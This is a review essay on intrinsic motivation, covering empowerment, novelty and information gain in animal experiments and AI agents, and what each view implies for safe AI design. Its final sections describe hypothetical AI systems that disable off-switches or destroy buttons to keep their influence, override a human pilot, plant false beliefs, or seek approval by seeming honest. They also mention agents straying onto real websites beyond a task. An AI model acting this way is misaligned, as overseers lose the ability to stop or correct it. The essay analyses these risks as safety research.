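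### Several motives at once

Dai and Gopnik, in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, put three motives into one statistical model and ran two tasks with about 40 adults in each. In the first task, people freely combined coloured objects for up to ten minutes to discover a hidden rule. In the second, they built objects from features such as colour and shape and tested them on a detector. The detector responded 80% of the time if an object had all the right features and 20% of the time otherwise.

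The table shows how a higher value of each quantity (by one standard deviation) changed the odds that someone would choose an action.

| Quantity | Combining objects | Testing on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | × 1.49 | × 1.56 |
| Information gain | × 1.12 | × 1.36 |
| Entropy | × 1.10 | × 0.87 |

Empowerment had the largest effect in both tasks, but information gain still had an effect after controlling for empowerment. People slightly preferred actions with high entropy in the first task and avoided them in the second. People whose exploration was higher in empowerment learned more in both tasks, whereas information gain predicted learning only in the second.

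This looks like a mixture whose proportions change with the task. But Dai and Gopnik defined information gain as a kind of novelty in the first task and as a reduction in uncertainty in the second, so the change in its effect may partly reflect the change in definition. They also paid participants a bonus for good performance, which gave them a practical reason to look for useful evidence.

### A region of random pictures

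Motives that usually lead to the same actions can lead to different ones when part of the world is purely random. Suppose a rat spends a long time with one of two devices. The first is a button that controls a lamp, and the rat presses the button half the time. The second is a screen that shows one of 50 pictures at random, whatever the rat does. The table gives the bits per step once the rat has learned how each device works.

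| Situation | Novelty | Surprise | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working button | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random screen | 5.6 | 5.6 | about 0 | 0 |

Novelty here is −log₂ of how often the rat has seen a picture or lamp state overall. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability of that outcome given what came just before. Information gain is how much the rat's beliefs about the world change. An agent that wants novelty or surprise will stay at the screen, while one that wants information will leave once it knows the pictures are random.

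Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built such a region into a maze of pictures and analysed the choices of 57 people. Clicking one of three discs under a picture led to another picture. Participants had to find a prize five times. They knew that there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but each person found the same one every time, worth 2 francs for some people and 3 or 4 for others. The region consisted of 50 pictures off the route to the prize, none of which held a prize. At each of these pictures, two discs led to another of the 50 at random and the third led out.

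People kept returning to the random region. Those who had found the 2-franc prize explored most, and their searches got no shorter over the four later rounds. Some people who had found the 4-franc prize also went to the region, although they could not hope for a better one. Thirty of the 57 could later draw the whole path from the maze's traps to the picture before the prize, so they weren't simply lost.

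The researchers compared models based on novelty, surprise and information gain, as well as one with no intrinsic reward. The novelty model fitted best in all three prize groups, followed by the information gain model. In the final round, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of individual clicks, compared with 33% by chance.

Empowerment was not among the candidates, but we can calculate it for this maze. On most of the route, the three discs led reliably to three different pictures, so one-step empowerment was 1.58 bits. In the random region it was 1 bit, because a person could control only whether to leave. Someone who knew the maze and wanted only to maximise one-step empowerment would have stayed out of that region. This counts against that simple version, though a fair test would have to fit an empowerment model to the data and try longer horizons.

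The experiment's main weakness for our purposes is that people were searching for money, and they may explore differently when nothing is at stake. The 2-franc group had a good reason to keep looking for a better prize, even if they looked in the wrong place for too long. The novelty model also had 27 adjustable parameters. Modirshanechi and colleagues say such models may be better understood as summaries of the data than as theories of how people think.

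### What animals will pay

Experimenters can measure how much an animal values information by making it give up food in exchange, as Kendall did with his pigeons. In a similar experiment in 2010, Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall let pigeons choose between getting food 20% of the time, with a light that signalled it in advance, and getting food 50% of the time, with lights that didn't help predict it. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, although it gave them less than half as much food.

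The useful light carries h(0.2), or 0.72 bits, of information about the food. But the pigeons couldn't act on it, so their empowerment over the food was zero after either choice. An animal that wanted only control should have taken the option with more food, or had no preference. Curiosity could explain the pigeons' choice, but hunger might be enough. They may have liked the light that always meant food and paid little attention to the one that meant none.

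In 2015 Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin found that monkeys make a similar trade, giving up some water to learn the result of a gamble early. The monkeys chose as if they valued information and water on a single scale, but neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing options, tended to represent the two separately. We would expect this if the brain keeps different motives apart until late in the decision, although other regions may combine them earlier.

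The classic experiments on control require extra effort from the animal instead. In 1963 Glen Jensen gave rats a dish of free food and a lever that delivered the same food, and many kept pressing the lever. Rats with more practice at the lever pressed it more, so habit may partly explain this. In a 1997 review, Ian Inglis, Björn Forkman and John Lazarus found that animals do less of this unnecessary work when they are hungrier. Klyubin and colleagues could see this as an overwhelming drive taking over, but a theory of competing drives also predicts it.

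In 1980 Charles Catania and Terje Sagvolden found that pigeons preferred several working keys to one, even though the food was the same. If we count only the food, the extra keys add no empowerment. The maximum occupancy principle fits this result better, because it rewards variety in an agent's own actions whether or not they change the outcome. The birds may also have preferred extra keys in case one stopped working.

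### One motive or a mixture

No single motive accounts for all of these results. Empowerment did best in Little Alchemy and in Dai and Gopnik's tasks, novelty did best in the maze of pictures, and the pigeons gave up food for signals they couldn't use. None of these experiments compared all the candidate motives, so some may have done best only because a better one wasn't tested.

The changes from task to task favour a mixture of drives, but they don't rule out a single objective, because a weighted sum of novelty, information and control is also a single objective. Researchers could test this possibility by having the same people play several games, with every quantity defined beforehand. If the weights estimated from one game predicted a person's choices in the others, one fixed formula would be enough. If each game needed new weights, researchers would also have to explain what sets them.

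A test that worked for hunger and thirst could show whether the desires for novelty and control are separate. Drinking doesn't relieve hunger, so perhaps a day of novelty doesn't reduce the desire for control. Suppose a rat can give up food pellets to enter either of two rooms. In one, a lever controls a familiar kind of lamp. In the other, new pictures appear regardless of what the rat does. Beforehand, some rats spend a day with a similar lever and lamp, some spend it watching new pictures, and some have neither.

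After a day of new pictures, a rat should give up fewer pellets to see more of them. It should also give up fewer for the lever if one motive lies behind both interests, but not if the motives are separate. The rats that spent the day with a lever would test empowerment directly, because a working lever is worth 1 bit however often a rat has used one. If those rats gave up fewer pellets for control the next day, and tiredness didn't explain it, they would be behaving as though they could have enough control, just as they can have enough food.

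## What artificial agents do with a single intrinsic objective

An engineer can build an agent with only one objective and watch what it does. This isn't possible with a rat, because an experimenter can't take away its hunger and fear and leave only a desire for control.

Researchers had tested empowerment as an agent's only objective mainly in simple settings, such as small grids and balancing poles, because more complex ones required too much computation. In the biggest test so far, Ji and colleagues trained agents in Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter (*Scaling Empowered Agents*, October 2026). At each step, an agent receives 1,345 numbers that describe its situation and chooses one of 17 actions, which let it collect materials, make tools, fight, eat and drink. The game lists 22 achievements, such as making a wooden sword, but these agents get no reward for them.

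### Learning skills and finding places to use them

Ji and colleagues assume that a state has high empowerment if an agent can carry out many different skills from it. They train one policy to carry out the skills and another to find good states to start them from.

The skill policy receives a random code and has to act in a way that reveals it. A neural network called a classifier compares the agent's starting state with a later one and guesses the code. The reward for carrying out skill z is

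r = log₂ [ q(z | s₀, s′) / p(z) ]

Here q is the probability the classifier gives to the correct code based on the starting state s₀ and the later state s′, and p is the probability of that code beforehand. With eight equally likely codes, the agent earns 3 bits if q is 1, 2 bits if q is 1/2, and nothing if q is 1/8, which is no better than chance. The real codes are lists of 16 numbers, so there are far more than eight. The agent earns little from two skills that lead to the same results, because the classifier can't distinguish them.

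The positioning policy moves the agent to states from which many skills work. Its reward in a state is the skill policy's average estimated value for eight random skills started there. In theory this average can't exceed the state's potential empowerment, so it is a cautious estimate. An agent with wood can build a crafting table and then make a sword or a pickaxe, so having wood should raise the estimate.

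In each episode the positioning policy acts for 100 steps, and then a randomly chosen skill runs for up to 900. Ji and colleagues describe this as accumulating empowerment and then spending it. An agent that only maximised empowerment might never spend any, which was Steiner's objection to Cannell. The fixed timetable avoids this problem, but the objective doesn't determine when the agent switches or which skill it then uses.

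### Tools, shelters and survival

After a billion steps of training, the agents unlocked 7 or 8 of the 22 achievements per episode. The best earlier method without outside reward, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. But to train the classifier, Ji and colleagues also copied states and tried new skills from them, which added about 0.9 uncounted steps for every counted one. Only the classifier learned from these extra steps, but they could account for part of the lead.

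In one episode, the positioning policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace, defeat an enemy or sleep. Early in training, one agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. Agents also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. An agent rewarded only for staying alive also learned to survive, but it didn't learn the more complex crafting. This is good evidence that seeking control leads to behaviour that seeking survival alone doesn't.

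The achievement counts are averages over five training runs, each tested in 128 random worlds. Each detailed example of behaviour comes from a single run. Ji and colleagues also show pictures of blocks that agents placed in the other four runs, but they selected these pictures, so we can't tell from them how often an agent builds a shelter.

### What the designers supplied

Ji and colleagues counted empowerment only over the agent's inventory, here a list of 12 numbers, and left out health, hunger and thirst. This affects what we can conclude from the achievement count, because 12 of Crafter's 22 achievements consist of collecting or making an inventory item, and 4 more consist of placing something that uses items up. An agent that seeks control over its inventory will tend to unlock these whether or not it is generally capable. It would help to run both this method and the earlier one twice,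 once with everything the agent senses and once with the inventory alone.

Another of their experiments shows how much behaviour under the same objective depends on the variables it covers. A simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, moved around a closed arena containing a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 numbers describing the ant and the ball, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and used its skills to move in different directions. When empowerment covered only the ball's position, the ant walked to the ball and used its skills to kick the ball around.

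Some versions allowed trivial ways to score high. In one, the classifier learned to recognise codes from tiny differences in the ant's state, so the ant could score high while hardly moving. With a more flexible classifier, the estimates were also higher and the ant's behaviour was worse. Ji and colleagues dealt with this by restricting the classifier's form and adding noise to its input so that it could detect only changes above a certain size, which in effect meant deciding themselves which differences were too small to matter.

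Ji and colleagues also had to make the agent explore. The formula for r contains a correction that compares the right code with the alternatives. Without it, the reward depends mainly on how far the network's representation of the agent's situation moves in the direction set by the code. The correction discourages exploration, so they left it out for the first 30% of training and phased it in over the next 50%. The table compares three versions.

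| When the correction applied | Achievements | Did it end up estimating empowerment? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | More than 9 | No |
| Phased in during training | 7 to 8 | Yes |
| From the start | Far fewer | Yes, but the values were low |

The version that didn't estimate empowerment therefore had the most achievements. Its reward for large changes seems closer to impact. The version that stayed closest to the formula throughout did worst, so the experiment doesn't show that empowerment alone produced the behaviour.

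I think choosing the variables brings biases back, because counting only the inventory amounts to an inborn tendency to attend to possessions. The bias is fairly weak because it doesn't specify that the agent should make a sword or what it should do with one. A defender of the single objective can also say that every agent needs some sensors, and that evolution could select sensors that increase empowerment, as in Klyubin and colleagues' simulation.

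But this doesn't address the reason for leaving out hunger. Empowerment counts a skill for becoming hungry and a skill for becoming full equally, because both give an agent the same control, whereas a drive has a preferred direction. The designers avoided the problem by removing hunger from the calculation, but the agent still had to eat to stay alive and keep control of its inventory. An animal might manage in the same way if starvation always came within its horizon.

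### Six objectives in many worlds

Ji and colleagues tested one objective in a few environments, while Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues compared six objectives across many environments in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025). Their program generated environments of 100 states, arranged as corridors and rooms. Some rooms were easy to enter and hard to leave, some had exits to distant places, and in some the agent's actions often took it to the wrong place. Each agent started without a map and learned one by keeping count of where its actions led.

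Five of the six intrinsic rewards were novelty, surprise, information gain, empowerment and maximum occupancy. The sixth favoured rarely visited states and those that lead to isolated regions. The researchers scored the agents on how quickly they visited every state, how accurate their maps became and how evenly they spread their visits.

Information gain was usually best for finding every state and making an accurate map, while novelty was best for visiting states evenly, but no objective was best in every case. In worlds with a room that was hard to leave, agents seeking novelty found new states fastest, because those seeking information kept trying untested actions that led back into the room. Novelty also did very well when the states formed one long corridor, but it was one of the worst objectives for discovery and mapping when the corridor had many branches, because its agents missed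 side passages.

Empowerment did poorly in every kind of world. Before an agent has tried an action, it assumes that the action is equally likely to lead to any of the 100 states. All untried actions therefore have the same predicted results, so an unexplored place appears to offer 0 bits of control. After trying an action once, the agent assigns a probability of about 50% to the result it saw, so familiar places look more controllable. The agents mostly stayed in places they already knew, usually the room that was hard to leave. Agents given the true map spent most of their time in the room with the most exits, as the theory predicts.

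Gruaz and colleagues point out that empowerment's inventors wanted it to guide agents to places where they have a lot of control, not to make them explore, and that most work on it assumes the agent already has a good model of the world. This is a fair defence of empowerment as a tool, but a weaker defence of it as an explanation of intelligence, because an intelligent agent has to get its model somehow. The Crafter agents had a similar problem and did much better when their training began with a reward that encouraged exploration.

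The comparison is unfair to maximum occupancy. Agents with this objective did worse than those seeking surprise, and they tended to stay in the room where actions went wrong. But the researchers used a version that rewards unpredictable results, and their worlds contained neither food nor death. In the original simulations, the need to stay alive gave the agents' behaviour much of its structure.

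A mixture of novelty and information gain, even with equal weights, scored close to the best on every criterion in every kind of world. In tests with a hidden outside reward, information gain was best for finding a reward that was there from the start or reaching one that appeared later at an announced place, while novelty was best for finding one that appeared later without warning. A mixture of three parts information gain to one part novelty did nearly as well as the best objective in all three cases.

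This supports the multiple-drive view more than the single-objective view, at least for exploration. A single-objective theorist could adopt the mixture of novelty and information gain as the objective, but would then need a reason for combining them. Dulberg and colleagues found that agents explored better when separate drives competed for control, so agents might also explore better if novelty and information gain competed. Gruaz and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because they added the two rewards together before their agents learned.

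### A dial with many settings

An agent with a perfect map can still get stuck. In his September 2026 research agenda, Belikov warns that an agent seeking empowerment may fixate on anything that is easy to control and has many states. For example, a dial with 64 settings gives 6 bits of empowerment to an agent that can turn it to any setting in one step. If the next best option nearby is a lamp switch, which gives 1 bit, the agent has no reason to leave the dial, even if the dial isn't connected to anything.

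The same thing can happen in less obvious ways. A robot with a notebook can earn many bits by filling it with random symbols, because anyone who reads the notebook later can tell exactly what the robot did. Two agents can each score highly by sending random messages and getting predictable replies, without telling each other anything useful. Belikov thinks that every reward based on information has a trap of this kind, and that changing the agent probably can't remove it. He says people enjoy computer games for similar reasons, but even addicts eventually have to stop because they run out of resources.

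His main remedy is to give the agent a limited supply of energy. Every action uses some, and when the supply runs low, the agent's movements become unreliable. It then has less control over the dial, so empowerment itself gives it a reason to recharge. Other agents could also help by disturbing the dial or competing for it, as could changing surroundings. Belikov notes that rivals won't help if they behave too predictably or if each agent keeps to its own toy.

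He proposes experiments to test the energy limit but doesn't report results. The limit should get the agent away from the dial, but I see nothing to stop it from returning once it has recharged. The energy supply also plays much of the role of hunger. A single-objective theorist can reply that the agent recharges only to regain control, so it has no separate drive to eat. Even so, the agent would just alternate between turning the dial and recharging unless the world offered something with more settings.

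*What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) develops representational empowerment, which shifts the agent's aim to controlling its own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues had proposed the idea in 2025. The agent builds a model of each world it enters and keeps a library of parts to reuse in other worlds. It scores each possible part by how much it would improve the agent's future ability to model and plan.

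A dial that affects nothing else should score low on this measure, because knowing about it hardly helps the agent understand or plan anything else. In Dai and colleagues' simulations, choosing parts in this way helped agents recover the structure of a world and transfer knowledge to new tasks more than exploration did. Removing the measure eliminated these benefits.

If the method worked in Crafter, an agent might discover that wood is worth tracking without its designers telling it to attend to the inventory. Ji and colleagues describe the relation between representation and empowerment as an open question. One difficulty is that the parts that help with planning depend on what the agent may later want to do. An agent that expects to need food could reasonably keep a different library from one that expects to need shelter.

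### Language models without an influence objective

The training that produces the most widely capable AI systems doesn't need a reward for empowerment, impact or keeping futures open. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. They then use reinforcement learning to train it on many tasks, such as solving maths problems, repairing programs and using software tools. A program, a person or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the kinds of behaviour that earn high grades more likely.

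These systems can write software, solve difficult problems and carry out long series of actions. This is strong evidence that a wide range of abilities doesn't require an explicit influence objective. It is weaker evidence that those abilities don't require seeking influence at all. Many graded tasks are easier for a system that can gain access to tools and information, so training may still encourage it to seek influence as a means of completing them.

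Language models don't clearly support either the case for one objective or the case for several. Prediction is a single objective, and training on it produces a great deal of knowledge. Silver and colleagues doubted in 2021 that prediction would be enough for using language with a purpose, and the later training of language models on graded tasks fits that doubt. Each grade is a number, so the reward view covers this training too, but the grades come from many tasks that people chose because they wanted the results.

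The training text also comes from people who were hungry, frightened, curious and fond of each other, and a model can learn from it without having any of their drives. Csaky argues that a model trained on internet text, with a superhuman memory for its patterns and little connection to action, can behave competently without the limits that shaped human intelligence. The success of language models is therefore better evidence of what machines need than of how a rat could become intelligent with no text to learn from.

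### Using empowerment as a test score

Even if nobody trains a language model to seek empowerment, researchers can measure how much it has. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, propose this as a way to assess ability without writing a separate test for every goal. Their measure is

E = average over states s of I(A; S₊ | s)

A is the agent's next action and S₊ is its situation a random number of steps later. This is a form of effective empowerment, since it depends on what the agent actually does. The same situation can have different descriptions, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", so Song and colleagues use neural networks that give similar representations to descriptions with similar meanings. In small text games, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly, their estimates for individual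 states correlated strongly with the calculated values (0.80 to 0.94).

Empowerment often rose and fell with the agents' success. Without a prompt to reason step by step before acting, agents' empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and their rewards fell too. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites for testing web agents, the correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 on three of four types of site, but only 0.39 across all four types together. Measures of how varied the agents' behaviour was had even lower correlations with reward. The web tests used only four models, including GPT-4o and o3, and newer systems have since overtaken them.

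The measure also picked out important moments. In one test, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before they could do their tasks. Typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average and typing an invalid one scored −0.112. (The estimate can be negative even though true mutual information can't.) Nobody had specified in the scoring program that passwords mattered. Scores for valid and invalid usernames didn't differ significantly, perhaps because a username gives no access without the password.

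But systems that fail at their tasks can sometimes have high empowerment too. Qwen2.5, an open model, did badly on tasks in a simulated copy of Reddit but had fairly high empowerment. In 40% of its attempts, it had left the simulation for real websites, where it could reach many new pages unrelated to the task.

In a simulated customer-service job for an airline, larger versions of the same model had more empowerment and succeeded more often. In a similar job for a shop, where every version failed at least 93% of the tasks, the smaller versions had more empowerment. They invented many commands that didn't exist, and each command produced a different error message. These mistakes raised their empowerment scores because they had a clear and varied effect on what happened next.

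## What the two views imply for safe AI design

Nobody trained the Qwen2.5 agents to leave their simulated Reddit for real websites. An AI that maximised its own influence would always have a reason to leave, because every new page it could reach would raise its score.

Suppose a machine controls three lamps, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment, and a person has an off-switch that lights a red lamp instead. If the person presses the switch one time in five, the machine's empowerment falls to 2.4 bits, so it can gain 0.6 bits by disabling the switch. If someone else controls another lamp, taking that over can add a further bit. Influence is the machine's goal, so this argument doesn't depend on showing that influence helps with most goals, as the theorems about power-seeking do. The goal sets no level of influence at which the machine would stop, and a more capable machine will find more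 things to take over.

Cannell calls an AI that maximises its own empowerment selfish, and neither he nor his critics propose building one. He instead wants an altruistic AI that maximises people's empowerment. He adds that it would probably also need some motivation to empower itself in order to learn, which would bring back part of the danger.

### A copilot that would not land

Yuqing Du and colleagues tried an early version of this idea in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). They used Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which a pilot has to land a spacecraft without crashing. They trained a copilot on a mixture of the game's usual reward and an estimate of the pilot's empowerment, based on how widely the craft's final states varied under random actions. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because landing would rule out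 most of the places the craft could still go.

Cannell replies that the game is too short to be a fair test. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead, a safe landing would leave the pilot with more options than hovering until the fuel ran out. This is true of the spacecraft only because landing leads to more options later. A protester who has friends tie her to a tree wants to be unable to leave, but an assistant that maximised her options would untie her.

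Changing the horizon doesn't solve this, because a short one makes the assistant hover over people and a long one makes it keep them saving resources they never spend. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) made the approach practical in larger environments by estimating empowerment with neural networks. But the assistant still aims to let people reach a wide range of future states, so it may still get in the way of a person who wants to settle for one of them.

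### Counting the goals a person can reach

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham replaced channel capacity with a count of the goals a person could achieve. Their 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revises the measure and derives most of its form from a list of conditions that a measure of power should meet. The AI needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would act if they had each one, but it doesn't try to learn which goal a person has.

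A goal g is a set of states the person might want the world to be in. The person's capability for it, C(g), is 1 if the world is already in one of those states. Otherwise it is the chance of getting there, reduced a little for each step of delay. The person's power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, which makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Suppose ζ is 2 and a person can choose between two certain outcomes. Each outcome has a capability of 1, so the squared capabilities sum to 2 and the person has 1 bit of power. Now suppose the person has two levers, each of which produces one of two outcomes by coin toss, and all four outcomes are different. Each outcome has a capability of 1/2, so the squared capabilities sum to 4 × 1/4 = 1 and the person has 0 bits of power. Channel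 capacity is 1 bit in both cases, because the two levers still lead to different outcomes.

This measure works better than empowerment in the spacecraft case. Landing is one of the pilot's possible goals, and a copilot that never allowed it would reduce the pilot's capability for that goal to zero.

### Sharing power among many people

An AI that affects many people also needs a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power into one score:

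P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all people

The parameter ξ controls how strongly the score protects people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1 and three people have 1 bit each, enough to choose between two things. The sum is 1.5. If the AI takes away one person's last choice, that person's contribution to the sum rises from 0.5 to 1. The sum then stays above 1.5, and the score is worse, however much power the AI gives to one of the others.

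But the AI can compensate by helping the other two. If it gives them 3 bits each, or eight options, the sum falls to 1.25 and the score improves. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k people with 1 bit each can never make up for one person losing their last choice if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For this to hold with 8 billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, and the score would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful people. They accept that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

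Two further steps combine these scores over time and over uncertain futures, and both favour power that is steady and predictable. The AI then chooses actions with better long-term scores more often, but doesn't always choose the best. Heitzig and Potham build in this restraint because they expect the measure to miss some important aspects of power.

### Menus, confirmations and a destroy button

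Heitzig and Potham work out what such an AI would do in several simple situations, including choosing how many options to offer a person. Suppose the person is 11 times as likely to pick the item they want as any particular other item. From a menu of 10, they get what they want 55% of the time, and their power is 1.6 bits. From a menu of 100, they get it only 10% of the time, and their power is 0 bits. A menu of 10 gives the person the most power, so the AI would offer 10 items. An AI that maximised channel capacity would instead offer as many as it could.

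The AI will also check an order before carrying it out. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the person's capability by 1%. If the AI obeys at once, the person's capability is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, capability rises to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, because the added delay reduces capability more than the extra check raises it.

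Promises help people in a similar way. In the 2025 version, the AI assumes that people prepare for the worst thing the AI hasn't ruled out. If it commits to a particular response to a command, people can use that command in their plans.

The way the AI treats stop buttons is more worrying. If it has a pause button and a destroy button, it will usually leave the first working and disable the second, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It may also disable the pause button if it expects people to press it too often or to lose too much help during a pause. These decisions depend on the AI's estimate of its usefulness, so an AI that overestimated its usefulness would be more likely to disable the buttons, even though people would have more reason to press them.

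Heitzig and Potham acknowledge other bad incentives. The AI might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them cooperate. It might also do research that people could only partly understand, and so gain more power than they did.

The 2025 version was tested in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn to help without knowing a person's goal. But there was only one person, so the experiment couldn't test how the robot would share power among several people. The 2026 paper contains no simulation.

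### People the assistant does not serve

An assistant can also harm people whose power it doesn't count. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned to help only the user. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps was lower than it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

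The experiment used 400 generated layouts, 100 for each set of abilities, and assistants trained with one of two objectives. The first objective was to maximise the user's effective empowerment, and the second was to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
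|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper counts any decrease, so a rate near 50% would not be surprising even if the assistant helped bystanders as often as it harmed them. The 96% rate is much harder to dismiss. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to prevent that interference. The other assistant had less reason to do this, because it calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander would move at random.

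In one of the layouts with the most harm, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal. In another, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the bystander there because freeing it never benefited the user.

An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user collected significantly less reward. A plain sum also lets a large gain for one person outweigh the loss of another's last remaining choice. Heitzig and Potham's score would limit such trade-offs, so it would be worth testing in the same layouts.

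### Drives that can be satisfied

Someone who holds the multiple-drive view can object to maximising anything without limit, including people's power. A rat stops eating when it is full, and an engineer could similarly give an AI targets that it stops pursuing once they are met.

Suppose an AI has a target of exactly 100 paperclips, and its homeostatic drive is the square of the difference between that target and the number it has. If it is rewarded for reducing the drive, it earns 100 points for going from 90 paperclips to 100 and loses 1 point for making one more. An AI rewarded for each paperclip would keep earning a point for every one it made, without limit.

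A target may not be enough to make the AI stop. If there is a one in a thousand chance that it miscounted by one, it can still gain 0.001 points on average by counting again, and it has nothing else to do. A second drive can give it a reason to stop. If the AI also has a target for stored energy, and a recount leaves it 0.1 units short, the recount lowers its score by 0.01 points, ten times the average gain.

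As with the rat's food and water, squaring the differences also means the AI gains most by pursuing the target it has neglected most.

The best objection to giving an AI targets it can fully meet is that it also has to keep meeting them. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent that must maintain itself for a long time in an unpredictable world needs to maximise its empowerment. Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, co-wrote the paper. By this reasoning, an AI that wanted only 100 paperclips would stop making more once it had them, but it might still seek control over anything that could ever take them away.

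Christov-Moore and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect vulnerable agents that depend on one another to protect each other's ability to act, since each keeps more options that way. They outline a framework for studying this but report no experiment. Their argument gives an AI a reason to look after people only while it needs them, so an AI that could repair itself and replace its human partners with machines would lose that reason.

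### Sympathy, approval and pride

A different approach is to give an AI drives that directly concern other people. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) considers what reward function he would give a hypothetical AI that learns as the human brain does. He would start from two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when a friend is happy and bad when the friend suffers. Approval Reward makes a person feel good when people they admire think well of them.

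He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same kind of selection, because a naive copy of the human brain would reproduce its flaws along with its strengths.

Sympathy and the desire for approval don't rely on satiation, and Byrnes doesn't think either drive is safe alone. A powerful AI with only sympathy might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, while one that wanted only approval might brainwash people into adoring it. He hopes the desire for approval can develop into pride in being honest and helpful, which would restrain sympathy. As evidence that pride needn't lead to manipulation, he points out that people sometimes care how they would look to a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash.

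Byrnes describes two ways to acquire such pride. In his example, Bob may take pride in knowing about wine because people he admires do, or because he loved wine first and came to admire others who shared his interest. Byrnes prefers the second way for an AI, because an AI that starts by seeking approval will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. He would give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and hopes this would grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. People could then ask it how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence.

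This is his favourite plan, but he writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail". He just thinks the alternatives are worse. His doubts include these:

- The AI might care about the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.
- Human honesty may depend partly on the risk of getting caught, and a far more powerful AI might face no such risk. Byrnes thinks some kinds of pride would survive this, but only with the right setup.
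- Sympathy could slowly win by shifting social norms until people accepted a world of drugged bliss. He thinks some strength of sympathy would avoid this but doesn't know what it is.
- If the AI keeps learning what is good from labelled examples, it will eventually meet situations where the labels are wrong. If it stops, the old lessons will lose their meaning as its understanding changes.

### Errors in a formula and errors in a drive

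The single-objective theorist can reply that nobody knows how to calculate what sympathy, approval and pride would produce in a machine. Byrnes considers both sides of whether pride would withstand a great imbalance of power, and he reaches only tentative conclusions. Heitzig and Potham's formula has serious faults too, but people can derive some of them from the mathematics before anyone builds the AI, including the disabled destroy button and the trade against one person's last choice.

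But an exact formula can still be wrong. This one calculates a score from a list of possible goals, a model of human behaviour and seven adjustable parameters, and an AI could pursue that score very competently even if one of them was mistaken. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to satisfy at least one goal on the list, but this doesn't guarantee that the list contains every goal that matters to people. If it left out privacy, for example, the score might not fall when the AI watched everyone all the time. Heitzig and Potham also warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, and they call for independent researchers to look for ways to make the whole approach fail.

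The two answers are more similar than their theories suggest, because Heitzig and Potham's score includes something close to satiation. With ξ at 1, raising a person's power from 1 bit to 2 lowers the sum inside the logarithm by 0.25, while raising it from 10 bits to 11 lowers the sum by only about 0.0005. The AI therefore has little reason to keep empowering people who already have a lot of power.

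The formula doesn't include the AI's own power, so it places no limit on that power. An impact penalty like the one Turner and colleagues designed could add a limit, since it penalises gains in an AI's abilities as well as losses. The designer would then have to decide how much help people should give up to keep the AI less powerful.
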